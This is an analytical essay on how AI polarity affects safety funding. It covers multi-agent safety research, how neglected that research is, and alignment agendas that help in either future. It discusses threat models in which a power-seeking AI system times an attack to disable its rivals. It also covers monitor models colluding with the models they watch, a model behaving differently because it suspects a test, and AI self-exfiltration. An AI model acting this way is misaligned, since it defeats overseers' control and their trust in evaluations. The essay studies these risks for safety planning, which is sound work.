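In their example, an agent receives a request for a financial report. It sends a second agent to search for news and company filings, a third to extract figures from those documents and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends, then combines the results. No agent in the group could have produced the report alone. If agents could find and hire each other for enough kinds of task, together they would amount to a general intelligence, even though no developer had built a generally intelligent model.

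The argument rests largely on cost. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and specialised agents multiply. Prices in late 2026 fit this argument. According to Tom's Hardware, Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 13 times as much per task as the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Carbon scores 59 on the index, and Flash scores 32. PYMNTS describes a cheap model from Meta that does routine work while a larger model plans. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents in the near future if they run on cheap models. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents need common standards for communicating, and general ability will emerge more slowly if connecting them remains difficult.

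Their other premise has held up less well. They wrote that no single model came close to the full range of human skills, and cited evidence that most models could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Models have improved rapidly since. If one model becomes good at nearly everything before networks of agents mature, general ability will appear first in that model rather than in a patchwork of agents, although a patchwork might still do most of the world's work because it is cheaper.

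A patchwork is also not necessarily multipolar. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may be copies of one base model and that one agent might coordinate them all. As with a million copies of one model, polarity depends on whether anyone can challenge the coordinator's owner.

Recognising a patchwork might be difficult, because there would be no single model for a developer to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking which tasks groups of agents can do that none of their members can, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They propose four layers of protection: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. The market would start out separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and people would check what leaves it. This separation would be hard to enforce, because much of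 agents' value comes from acting in the outside world. The layers also protect people well only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

### The timing of an attack

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how many superintelligences will shape the future. They consider general AI systems that plan strategically, seek power and improve themselves. Their first premise is that such systems would be capable enough to decide the future almost alone. The second is that the first of these systems would want to disable its rivals before they could interfere with its plans, and the third is that the rivals would foresee this and prepare a defence. The outcome then depends on whether the attack or the defence is ready first.

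Let A be the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, D the time the second system needs to build a defence, and L how far the second system lags behind. The outcome is unipolar if

A < L + D

The time each system needs to develop these abilities cancels out because it is the same for both. Suppose an attack takes about 30 days, a defence takes three and the second system lags by 15. The second system is then ready on day 18, well before the attack would finish, and the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3% if each figure is uncertain by a few days. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes six, a unipolar outcome is almost certain.

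If two such systems were seven weeks apart, the second would survive only if an attack took longer than seven weeks plus the time to build a defence. So a lead that is small by commercial standards can still give the leader time to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that defence likely takes longer than attack, and that the lag is likely longer than an attack. Either would be enough for a unipolar outcome. Their argument draws partly on cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender who each find one flaw in the same software have probably found different flaws, so the attack succeeds. Defence may gain the advantage when both sides spend enough to find nearly all the flaws. Recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's list includes an October 2026 report that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users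 received them, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon to people who defend computer systems before releasing it more widely, which could shorten the time defence takes.

As Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make their model more realistic, it becomes less favourable to attack. A system that doesn't know whether it is in the lead has more reason to defend itself, because a rival may already be preparing to attack. Adding rivals also makes attack less attractive, since a system must defeat all of them to produce a unipolar outcome. But the model still assumes that systems won't bargain. They defend this assumption with the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties may fight when they have reasons to lie about their strength or can't trust each other to keep a deal. For example, a leader could accept concessions from its rival and attack anyway.

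This simple model and Bostrom's example differ in what decides a fight. In the model, an attack succeeds if it comes before the defence is ready and fails otherwise, so the size of the leader's advantage in ability makes no difference. If the stronger side is more likely to win, rapid self-improvement matters again, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that their result about development time would no longer hold.

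### Ten systems and a 10% chance

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a multipolar future would probably be safer. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If only one shapes the future, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many shape it, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side, and they may be able to protect people or bring them into alliances, as small countries sometimes gain influence by joining larger ones.

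The argument depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people. With ten independent systems, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance that at least three are aligned is only 7%, which is worse than the 10% chance with a single system. In a very large population, the aligned share is almost always very close to 10%. If protecting humanity takes 20%, the multipolar future almost certainly fails, while the unipolar one still has a 10% chance of succeeding.

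The systems are also unlikely to be independent, because models with similar training may well share flaws. Suppose there is some chance that alignment succeeds or fails for all ten systems together.

| Aligned systems needed to protect humanity, out of ten | All independent | 50% chance of a shared fate | Certain shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| At least three | 7% | 9% | 10% |
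| At least six | 0.01% | 5% | 10% |

If the systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, ten of them are no safer than one. Similarity among systems is harmful if humanity needs only one of them to be aligned, but it gives humanity its best chance if most of them must be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a related trade-off in which greater variety may make it harder for one system to defeat all the others, but also makes it harder to align them all by the same method.

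Conflict lowers the value of a multipolar future too. If one ally is enough and the systems are independent, the multipolar future stays safer than the unipolar one unless conflict ruins more than 85% of the cases in which humanity has an ally. If the systems all turn out the same way, any risk of ruinous conflict makes the multipolar future worse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that frequent conflict could reverse their conclusion.

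The assumed 10% chance that each system is aligned also need not stay fixed. Single-agent alignment research could raise it. If it reached 90%, a single system would probably be aligned, but ten independent systems would include at least one misaligned system 65% of the time.

### Changing the odds instead of hedging

If one future is better, funders could try to make it more likely instead of preparing for both. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds such work, argues that people have neglected multipolar futures because they assume that unipolar ones are more likely and safer. It lists the dangers of putting one organisation in charge: permanent commitment to the wrong values, ruthless people competing for control, a single point of failure, and rival states that might strike first to prevent a takeover. It also describes dangers of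 multipolar futures, such as weapons in many hands, repeated attempts at takeover, and competition that leaves everyone worse off. The essay claims only that multipolar futures deserve more attention, not that they are better or more likely.

Its proposals include AI assistants that negotiate agreements for their users, and software made of isolated parts, so that breaking into one doesn't expose the rest. It also favours specialised scientific tools over general agents and supports encryption that would let organisations train models together without sharing their data.

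The most basic objection is that informed people disagree about which future is better. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that readers who prefer a unipolar future should do the opposite of everything the two recommend. Two funders with opposite views could therefore spend a lot of money cancelling out each other's work. This is less of a problem if each funds research that helps in the future it expects. A reader of the Foresight essay argues that having more systems raises the chance that at least one is well aligned, but also the chance that at least one is badly aligned. The same reader sees an advantage in having more than one system, because people could tip the balance in a conflict between two systems even if they could defeat neither alone.

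Some ways of promoting a multipolar future could make the world less safe. Having more AI projects would shorten the lag between them, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that it would also make it harder for people to agree not to build power-seeking systems, or to detect and shut down dangerous ones. They expect direct attempts to change attack, defence or lag times to be expensive and of uncertain effect, especially for a charity trying to influence companies with far larger budgets.

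A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, compares steering towards the better future with research that improves one of them. Suppose one future is better than the other by 10 points on some scale, a funder is 60% sure which one it is, and a grant would make the favoured future one percentage point more likely. On average the favoured future is better by 2 points, so the grant is worth 0.02 points. A research grant that improves a multipolar future by one point is worth 0.5 points if that future has a 50% chance, which is 25 times as much. If the difference were 50 points and the funder 90% sure, the steering grant would be worth 0.4 points, nearly as much as the research grant. Steering makes sense for funders who have strong, well-founded views about which future is better and a realistic way to change the odds.

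Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws would both help defenders against a leading AI system and protect people from a misaligned one, so funders who disagree about polarity could all support it. Cooperative AI research may also affect the odds. If AI systems could make credible promises, a leader and its rivals might prefer trade to war, and more than one would survive.

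Research on commitment also affects how much AI systems should know about each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping them uncertain about their position in the race, because a leader that is unsure of its lead is less likely to attack. But between parties that can bargain and keep agreements, better information often prevents conflict. One funder's support for secrecy may therefore undermine another's support for credible agreements.

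### Why 50% does not mean half the budget

Even with a reliable probability, a funder would not know how much to spend on each kind of research, because the best split also depends on what one more researcher can achieve. That is why the best number of multi-agent researchers out of 1,000 was 130 in one earlier example and 24 in another, though both assumed a 50% chance of a multipolar future.

A probability may also cover only some of the futures a funder needs to consider. In one example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign plausible-looking chances to the possible orderings of lag, attack and defence, and get at least a 92% chance of a unipolar outcome, assuming that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists. A funder who thinks there is a 30% chance that such an AGI will exist would get a 28% chance, or a little more, of a unipolar future by this route. The funder would still need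 to estimate separately what happens if AI systems remain under human control.

Polarity can also change over time. Several developers might share the lead for ten years before one of them wins. Even if a forecaster gave a 90% chance of an eventual unipolar future, research on collusion or conflict between AI systems would still be useful during those ten years, because a disaster in that period could determine who wins or whether anyone does.

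Two multipolar futures with the same probability can call for different research. If ten companies use nearly the same training method, a funder may do the most good by looking for flaws that all their models share. If the companies build very different systems, finding a flaw in one protects against only that one, and research on how the systems interact becomes more valuable.

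## How neglected multi-agent safety is

The example of a thousand researchers assumed that 50 of them (5%) already do multi-agent work. Judging by published counts of people and papers, the real share seems nearer 1%. Nobody keeps a proper census, though, and each count leaves out work that a funder might want to include. "Multi-agent" also covers some subjects that companies pursue eagerly and others that almost nobody studies.

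### Counting people

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a yearly survey of the field, has the most detailed head count. It sorts technical work into research agendas and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most of them. The 2025 edition, which covers the year ending November 2025, lists six agendas under the heading *Multi-agent first*.

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
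|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Use game theory to predict how groups of AI agents behave | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Build tests and audits for settings with several AI systems | 10–15 |
| Aligned to who? | Make AI respect the values of many different communities | 5–15 |
| Aligning to context | Fit an AI system to a social role, such as adviser | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Derive an AI system's rules from models of civic debate | 5–10 |
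| Aligning what? | Align institutions, economies or cultures that involve AI, instead of single agents | 5–10 |

The six agendas add up to 40 to 65 FTEs, but only those on theory and tools, with 20 to 25 FTEs, are mainly about multiple AI systems. Most of the others are about how AI should treat many people who disagree, which is closer to what Critch and Krueger call multi/single delegation. A funder who reads that 65 people work on multi-agent problems would overestimate the number studying conflict or collusion between AI systems by a factor of about three.

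By comparison, the reviewers estimate that more than 500 FTEs do routine post-training alignment, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. That is at least 20 times the labour that goes into theory and tools for several AIs. The comparison is a little unfair, because post-training teams also make products more pleasant to use, and a company would employ many of the same people even if it cared nothing about safety.

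Theory and tools for several AIs make up roughly 1% of the FTEs in the whole survey. The estimates for all work outside the multi-agent group add up to about 1,600 FTEs at the low end and 3,300 at the high end. Some single-agent agendas are just as small. The reviewers estimate fewer than ten FTEs for several theoretical agendas and 5 to 50 for AI control, which develops safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to get around them.

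These numbers are rough. The reviewers say they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. They used only public information, so they would miss a team that publishes nothing. After publication, a member of one listed group reported that three titles in the group's entry didn't belong to real papers, although the links were correct. An error like that doesn't change the head counts, but it is a reason not to rely on any single entry.

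Double counting is a bigger problem. The same person can appear under several agendas, and at least five names, including Lewis Hammond and Allan Chan, appear under both theory and tools. The total of 20 to 25 is right if the reviewers divided each person's time between the two, but the true number could be as low as 10 to 15 if they counted the same people in full both times. The rest of the survey has the same problem, since one interpretability researcher may appear under four or five headings. Double counting therefore probably distorts the head count more than the 1% share.

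### What academic game theory would add

The reviewers include only technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from causing large unintended harms. This leaves out most academics who study how agents interact, such as economists who work on price fixing and computer scientists who studied multi-agent systems long before language models existed.

Suppose that 1,000 such academics exist and that 5% of their work is useful for multi-agent safety. Both numbers are guesses. They would add 50 FTEs, more than double the number who work on theory and tools. The next table shows how much that matters to a funder, using the low end of each estimate and the earlier assumption that multi-agent work is on average 0.15 times as useful as single-agent work.

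| What the funder counts | Multi-agent FTEs | Other FTEs | Value of the next person in multi-agent work, relative to single-agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and tools, if the same people do both | 10 | 1,600 | 24 |
| Theory and tools | 20 | 1,600 | 12 |
| Theory and tools, leaving post-training teams out of the other side | 20 | 1,100 | 8 |
| All six multi-agent agendas | 40 | 1,600 | 6 |
| Theory and tools, plus 50 FTEs of academic work | 70 | 1,600 | 3.4 |

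Under these assumptions, the next person does more good in multi-agent work in every row, and academics would have to contribute about 220 useful FTEs to change that. But if a funder rates the usefulness of multi-agent research in a multipolar future at 0.05 instead of 0.3, every number in the last column falls by a factor of six. The ratio for theory and tools is then 2, or about 0.6 with academics included, so this funder's decision depends on whether game theorists count as multi-agent safety researchers.

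There are two reasons to be careful with the academic row. Ordinary machine learning research also helps single-agent alignment, so a funder who adds outsiders to one side should add them to the other. And a funder who has already lowered the tractability estimate to allow for outsiders, as 80,000 Hours does, would correct for them twice by also using this row.

It is also unclear how much of game theory carries over to AI systems. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that developers can copy an AI system perfectly, so it may end up dealing with copies of itself. They also note that AI systems might show each other their code, which could make their promises more credible. Standard results about bargaining may not hold for such systems. If so, the 5% figure is too high, and the field's size is closer to the smaller head count.

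### Counting papers

A separate count, from a study of how AI safety research treats racial harm, also comes to about 1%. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract, picked out 2,182 safety papers and gave each a main subject. Multi-agent safety was the main subject of 19 papers (0.9%), compared with 761 for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 422 for red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

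That method misses multi-agent work in several ways. It assigns each paper only one main subject, so a study of how one hijacked agent attacks another could count as red-teaming. The ten conferences it covers don't include specialist conferences on multi-agent systems and game theory. A paper on cooperation between agents that doesn't mention safety in its abstract would probably count as ordinary machine learning.

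Conference papers are also a poor measure of what AI safety groups do. Silva found only two papers on AI control in six years, while the Shallow Review lists 22 pieces of work on control from a single year, many of them outside the big conferences. It lists 24 on theory and tools for several AIs. The 19 conference papers therefore show that multi-agent safety has hardly entered mainstream machine learning, which is a somewhat different problem from having few researchers. A field missing from the main conferences has trouble attracting doctoral students, who need to publish there to get jobs.

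Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into one category. They put 31 in the largest category, improving human feedback, and none in multi-agent safety.

The count of zero papers is too low, as Delaney and colleagues explain. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for how agents behave in groups, and had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. Their search missed such work because the first author worked elsewhere or because the title didn't contain the right keywords. The 2024 count is also weak evidence about 2026, since it found no papers on AI control either, and AI control has since become an established agenda with its own teams.

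The lowest count in circulation, six papers on the safety of many AI systems together, is easy to misread because it covers only papers selected for connecting AI safety with AI ethics, a field that mostly studies present harms such as discrimination. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) started from 3,555 papers, about half from each field. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field or combined the concerns of both, and 163 papers scored high enough on at least one measure. Another model then sorted the contents of those 163 into 15 themes. The rarest theme, found in six papers, was that safe individual systems can still be unsafe together, which includes collusion, failures of coordination and systems that all fail at once.

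So the six papers are a share of 163, not of 3,555. A paper on collusion that never discusses AI ethics isn't eligible, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list collusion between agents among the concerns that appear mostly in the safety papers. Nobody independently checked how the model sorted the themes. The count of six reflects how seldom the two communities discuss this problem with each other, which matters because they share relevant knowledge. Safety researchers worry that aligning each agent separately is not enough, and ethics researchers have pointed out that agents built from the same components may share the same flaws.

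### Which parts are neglected

In 2020, soon after publishing the survey with Krueger, Critch gave ten existing research areas scores out of ten for how much they help with existential safety, which means preventing harms comparable to human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. The table adds to his scores the product of helpfulness and 2020 neglect, which gives a rough idea of where one more person would have helped most.

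| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Product | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability for machine learning | 8 | 7 | 56 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 48 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 35 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (theory of what an agent is) | 3 | 8 | 24 | 7 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 24 | 3 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
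| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Critch classifies two of the ten areas as involving several AI systems. Accountability research, which looks for ways to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do, has the highest product of the ten. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents together through trial and reward, has a product one seventh as large. Computational social choice, which designs algorithms for group decisions, has the third-highest product, although it needs only one AI system and several people.

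Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because he expected it mostly to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which could endanger people. He made a partial exception for projects that train agents separately and get them to cooperate in competitive settings, since these might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets. But he worried that even this research could help machines cooperate with each other in ways that exclude people. He still rated the area 6 out of 10 for educational value, because its researchers see directly how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well.

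Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective", and multiplying them makes some of their problems worse. He often judges neglect against how large he thinks an area ought to be, so a high neglect score partly reflects a high opinion of the area, and the product counts that opinion twice. He says he would have given human–robot interaction a 2020 neglect score of 3 instead of 4 if he had judged only its size, which would cut its product from 24 to 18. The neglect scale also includes zero, which implies that another researcher would add no value, whereas in the logarithmic model another researcher always adds some.

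He expected interpretability's neglect score to fall from 6 to 2 by 2030, and companies to pay for much of the work because it would speed up their products. In 2026, interpretability is the largest subject among Silva's safety papers, at 35%, so this forecast seems to be coming true early.

His forecast that neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning would reach 0 is harder to check, because much of the interest has moved to groups of language-model agents. Research on those groups is active. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of ways to check AI agents, classed 47 of 262 papers (18%) as mainly multi-agent. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in groups of language-model agents, cites seven earlier reviews of multi-agent systems and ten more on related subjects. With that many reviews available, another one by a newcomer will probably add little.

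The 18% and the 0.9% can both be right because they measure different things. People who build agents write many papers on how well groups of them work. *Beyond Component Testing* found that 36 of the 49 uses of evidence in multi-agent papers were standard tests, or benchmarks. Very few papers used evidence from monitoring agents as they ran, and none used an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This fits Critch's expectation that the area would grow without becoming more concerned with the public interest. A score of 0 may turn out to be right for work on making groups of agents perform better, but it would be wrong for work on keeping them from harming people.

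Funders therefore can't reliably judge how neglected a project is from its label. A grant for "multi-agent AI" could fund another benchmark of agents that write software together, when many already exist. A grant labeled "accountability" might fund research on tracing which of four agents caused a loss, a problem hardly anyone works on.

### Whether companies will do it anyway

If companies will do multi-agent safety research for their own reasons, charitable funding would add little. One reason to expect this is that products now depend on it. Delaney and colleagues predicted that agents that interact and cooperate well would become more valuable as companies deploy more agents. A customer who uses one agent to plan a project and five to carry it out will complain if they overwrite each other's files. A developer who fixes this sells more, so the work doesn't need outside funding.

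The same reasoning explains much of the pattern in Critch's table. He gave robustness and preference learning very low neglectedness scores because companies need them to sell products and advertisements.

The reply is that companies fix the problems their own customers notice and leave the ones that arise between companies. Suppose two companies run agents that trade electricity, and the agents sometimes set off price spikes together. Suppose also that the spikes cost each company $3 million a year and other buyers $4 million, and that a fix costs $5 million a year. Neither company will pay $5 million to save $3 million, although the fix would prevent $10 million of losses. If they split the bill, each pays $2.5 million and saves $3 million. If the fix costs $7 million, the companies won't buy it even together, because they lose only $6 million between them and have no reason to count the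 other buyers' losses.

Such agreements are hard to reach. Delaney and colleagues point out that testing whether two companies' systems interact safely may require the companies to work together, which can raise antitrust concerns, add costs and expose trade secrets. Companies also face less pressure from reputation and regulation. A company's reputation suffers when its own system fails, but when several systems fail together it may be unclear whom to blame, which also makes it hard for regulators to write rules. Critch similarly argues that the law deals more easily with harms that have one responsible party. He therefore expected harms that several parties cause together to remain after companies had dealt with those that one product causes alone.

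Companies would sometimes lose money by solving multi-agent safety problems. Delaney and colleagues mention signs that fairly simple fuel-pricing programs have already colluded. If two sellers' agents learn to keep prices high, both sellers earn more at their customers' expense, and the agents' developer has satisfied clients. An outside funder or a competition authority is much more likely than the sellers or the developer to pay for research on detecting such collusion.

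Some AI safety plans use one model to monitor another, and they fail if the two cooperate against the people in charge. A developer that relies on such a monitor has a strong reason to study collusion between its own models, and this work would look like single-agent safety research from outside. The neglect of collusion within one company should therefore be judged separately from the neglect of other kinds.

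There is evidence that companies can cooperate when they all benefit. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), a history of software agents on the web, describes protocols from payment networks and shared work on agents under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts common software projects. Standards like these remove some of the gaps between companies, because every firm gains when its agents can connect to others and get paid. They do less to prevent harms to people outside the transaction, and pricing agents that follow a payment protocol can still overcharge customers.

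Companies may also do more multi-agent safety research than they publish. Delaney and colleagues note that a company might keep safety research private because it also makes systems more capable, or because writing it up takes time. They also note that senior people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which suggests the companies are more interested than their lack of papers implies. But private research is less useful for interactions between agents than for a single model. A company can align its own model with a secret method, but a method for making two companies' agents deal safely with each other usually works only if both companies know it.

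Critch gives another reason to fund this work outside companies. Governments rarely require something that looks technically impossible, and a company that would prefer no rule can say that nobody knows how to comply. That objection is convincing if researchers are ten years away from a method for tracing which agent caused a harm, but much weaker if a working method already exists. On this view, public research on accountability is useful partly because it makes a rule possible, and a company that expects to pay to comply with the rule has little reason to fund it.

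Delaney and colleagues concluded in 2024 that companies had published little on multi-agent safety and were unlikely to gain much stronger reasons to do more. They reached the same conclusion about research on deliberately misaligned test models and on systems that are safe by design. They expected progress to be slow without money or effort from governments, charities or universities. That prediction assumes current liability rules. If a court or a law made every developer whose agents contributed to a harm pay part of the damages, companies would have a reason to study how their agents interact with rivals' agents, and funders could leave more of the work to them.

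## Alignment research that pays off in both futures

A funder who can't credibly estimate how likely a future with one powerful AI system is, rather than many, may prefer research that helps in either case. Much alignment research seems to, but whether a particular agenda does depends on how it is supposed to prevent harm.

### A test for robustness

An agenda's mechanism is the chain of steps that leads from a research result to less harm. The agenda is robust to polarity if none of these steps depends on who else has a powerful AI system. You can test this by writing down the steps and imagining that a rival with an equally capable system appears, or that the last rival disappears. If every step still works, the agenda passes.

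A seat belt protects a driver whether the road is empty or crowded, while a traffic light helps only when others are on the road. Alignment research that is useful in both futures is like the seat belt. Traffic lights still save many lives, and an agenda that is useful in only one future can also be well worth funding, but its value depends on how many powerful AI systems there are.

An agenda that passes can still be worth different amounts in the two futures, even though the method works the same way in both, because the number of developers who must use it differs. If any unsafe system can cause a catastrophe, each of ten independent developers would need about a 99% chance of adopting a safety method to give the same protection as a single developer with a 90% chance.

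A mix of two specialised agendas can do better in both futures than a single agenda that is useful in either, so being useful in either future doesn't automatically make an agenda the best choice.

### Five agendas

Intent alignment is the clearest example of research that helps in both futures. Its methods train or check one system on behalf of one principal, without involving a rival. In a unipolar future, it keeps a system nobody can stop from pursuing aims nobody chose. The outcome then depends heavily on who the principal is, because a perfectly loyal system would also serve a dictator. In a multipolar future, it lets each principal keep control of its own system, which removes one source of disaster but doesn't resolve conflicts between principals. There is a separate dispute about how much research on bargaining and conflict is needed to address them. The benefits of intent alignment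 disappear if it makes systems so slow or expensive that the developers who matter don't use it.

Interpretability researchers look inside a model for signs that its good behaviour is misleading, such as internal patterns linked to deception. In a unipolar future, this could reveal a flaw while the dominant system can still be corrected. In a multipolar future, every developer can use the same tools, and a flaw found in one model may also exist in others with similar training. But a developer can't look inside a rival's model without permission, so the tools give it confidence only in its own models.

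The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that some leading developers already use interpretability to supplement alignment tests and to monitor running models. The Consensus also reports uncertainty about how often these tools beat simpler methods. If the tools don't beat them, interpretability research would not pay off in either future.

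Evaluation and auditing prevent harm by showing what a system can do or tends to do, so that somebody can repair it, restrict it or hold it back. The testing is useful in both futures, but what developers do about the results may depend on their rivals. In a unipolar future, audits matter most if outsiders run them and can make the leading developer act on the results. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's safety framework still relies largely on self-reporting, with outside review only under narrow conditions.

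In a multipolar future, audits also let rivals check one another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to matching its competitors' safety standards for the most capable models if it has strong evidence that all those competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Companies will struggle to produce such evidence without audits that their rivals trust.

This research stops being useful in either future if models recognise tests and behave differently in them. The Singapore Consensus cites an evaluation of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

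Information security helps in both futures, but less than it seems to. It stops thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. In a unipolar future, this prevents a theft from creating a rival with no interest in safeguards, and in a multipolar one it slows the spread of dangerous systems. But a stolen model is useful to a thief only if nothing as good is available for free. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so preventing a theft may not delay the thief for longer than that. If open-weight models caught up, most of the benefit would disappear.

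Anthropic recommends that developers of the most powerful models defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights, so how much security a company needs depends on who its rivals are and what they have agreed to. But one part of security, stopping an AI system from copying itself out of the company that runs it, is useful no matter who else has a powerful system.

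Developers can also try to shape a model's dispositions, or general tendencies. One to avoid is spite, the willingness to accept a loss so that someone else loses too. Suppose an agent scores an outcome as its own gain minus *s* times the other party's gain. It scores giving up 1 to make the other party lose 3 as −1 + 3*s*, so it will do this whenever *s* is above one third. In a unipolar future, a spiteful system might punish people who had resisted it even when it gained nothing by doing so. In a multipolar future, spite makes wars that hurt both sides more attractive and threats more believable.

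A developer can train a model to be less spiteful without involving a rival, so the method can be used in either future. In a future with many powerful systems, the benefit still grows with the number of developers who do this. A model that never retaliated might invite attack, so the training would have to remove spite without removing self-defence.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence that such training could be done without weakening a model much. Adding artificially written text to the data from which a model first learns improved its later alignment, with a marginal effect on its general abilities. The experiments concerned alignment broadly, so they provide little evidence about spite in particular. The benefit would also be lost if further training undid the disposition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, describes evidence that some later training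 changes a model's refusals more readily than its deeper knowledge and reasoning. That evidence covers selected models and doesn't show that such training affects only style.

### The alignment tax

The benefit of most of these agendas depends on whether developers are willing to accept the alignment tax, which is the extra money, computing power, testing time or loss of ability involved in making an AI system aligned rather than unaligned. If a company could build a system for $100 million without precautions and $110 million with them, the tax would be 10%. *Alignment tax*, an entry in the EA Forum's online guide, credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses. People can find ways to pay the tax, by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, or they can find ways to reduce it.

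In a 2021 online discussion about what to prioritize if powerful AI arrives gradually and in many hands, an alignment researcher said that a low alignment tax, meaning little extra computing power or time spent on safety, helps in both futures but for different reasons. In a fast race that one developer will win, some developers will accept the tax and others won't, and a low tax makes it more likely that the winner is one who accepts it. In a slow race with many survivors, every competitor has to be persuaded to accept it. They might all accept 1% more training time, but the researcher saw much less hope if safety took 100 times the computing power and three more years of testing.

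The same researcher thought that if an agenda found only an expensive way to build safe AI, the result would almost certainly be useless in a gradual multipolar world. In a unipolar world it would be "probably useless", with some chance that a careful developer was far enough ahead to use it and still win.

The longer a developer's lead, the larger the alignment tax it can accept without losing first place. Suppose the next system takes a year to build, all developers work at the same speed, and the tax takes the form of extra development time. A developer that is six months ahead can then take up to 50% longer and stay in first place, while one that is two weeks ahead can take about 4% longer. The gap between the top models in autumn 2026 was less than two months of progress, which by this calculation allows a tax of at most 17%. A developer with no lead can't take any extra time without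 falling behind, unless its rivals also take longer.

The same alignment agenda therefore has different targets in the two futures. For a unipolar future, a funder could reasonably support a much safer method that doubles costs, if the likely leader is careful and far ahead. For a multipolar future without agreements, a somewhat less safe method that adds 1% to costs might prevent more harm because more developers would use it.

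Anthropic has written a similar rule into its policy. If it has a model that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The stated reason for this limit is that if one developer stopped while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says the conditions for a delay have not yet been met, so the rule is untested, though it is evidence of the company's intentions and its reading of the market.

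Earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Anthropic dropped this in February 2026. Semafor's *anthropic eases ai safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's explanation that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also note that the old promise let Anthropic out if competitors didn't match it, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

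### How low the tax has to be

Competitors may tolerate more than 1%. The alignment researcher in the 2021 discussion pointed out that companies want to keep control of their AI systems and also worry about lawsuits, reputation and their own employees. Another participant expected small accidents during a gradual transition to frighten customers and regulators into demanding safety. The person who started the discussion doubted that a trillion-dollar company would give up 10% of its budget without great public pressure.

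The safety tax may also fall on only a few actions. The essay *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) points out that if 0.1% of a system's actions carry nearly all the catastrophic risk, a developer could spend 100 times as much on those actions and raise its total costs by only about 10%. A company can also route dangerous steps through a few trusted systems, just as firms give only a few employees access to the bank account. Safety methods that looked too expensive to use under competition might then be worth developing.

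Whether this works depends on how well developers can identify the dangerous actions. If they have to apply the costly treatment to 1% of actions instead of 0.1%, total costs roughly double. The extra spending doesn't protect anyone from the dangerous actions they miss. The Singapore Consensus notes that people can sometimes split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, and such a task could avoid the expensive checks. In a multipolar future, the steps might also be spread over several companies' systems, none of which would process the whole task.

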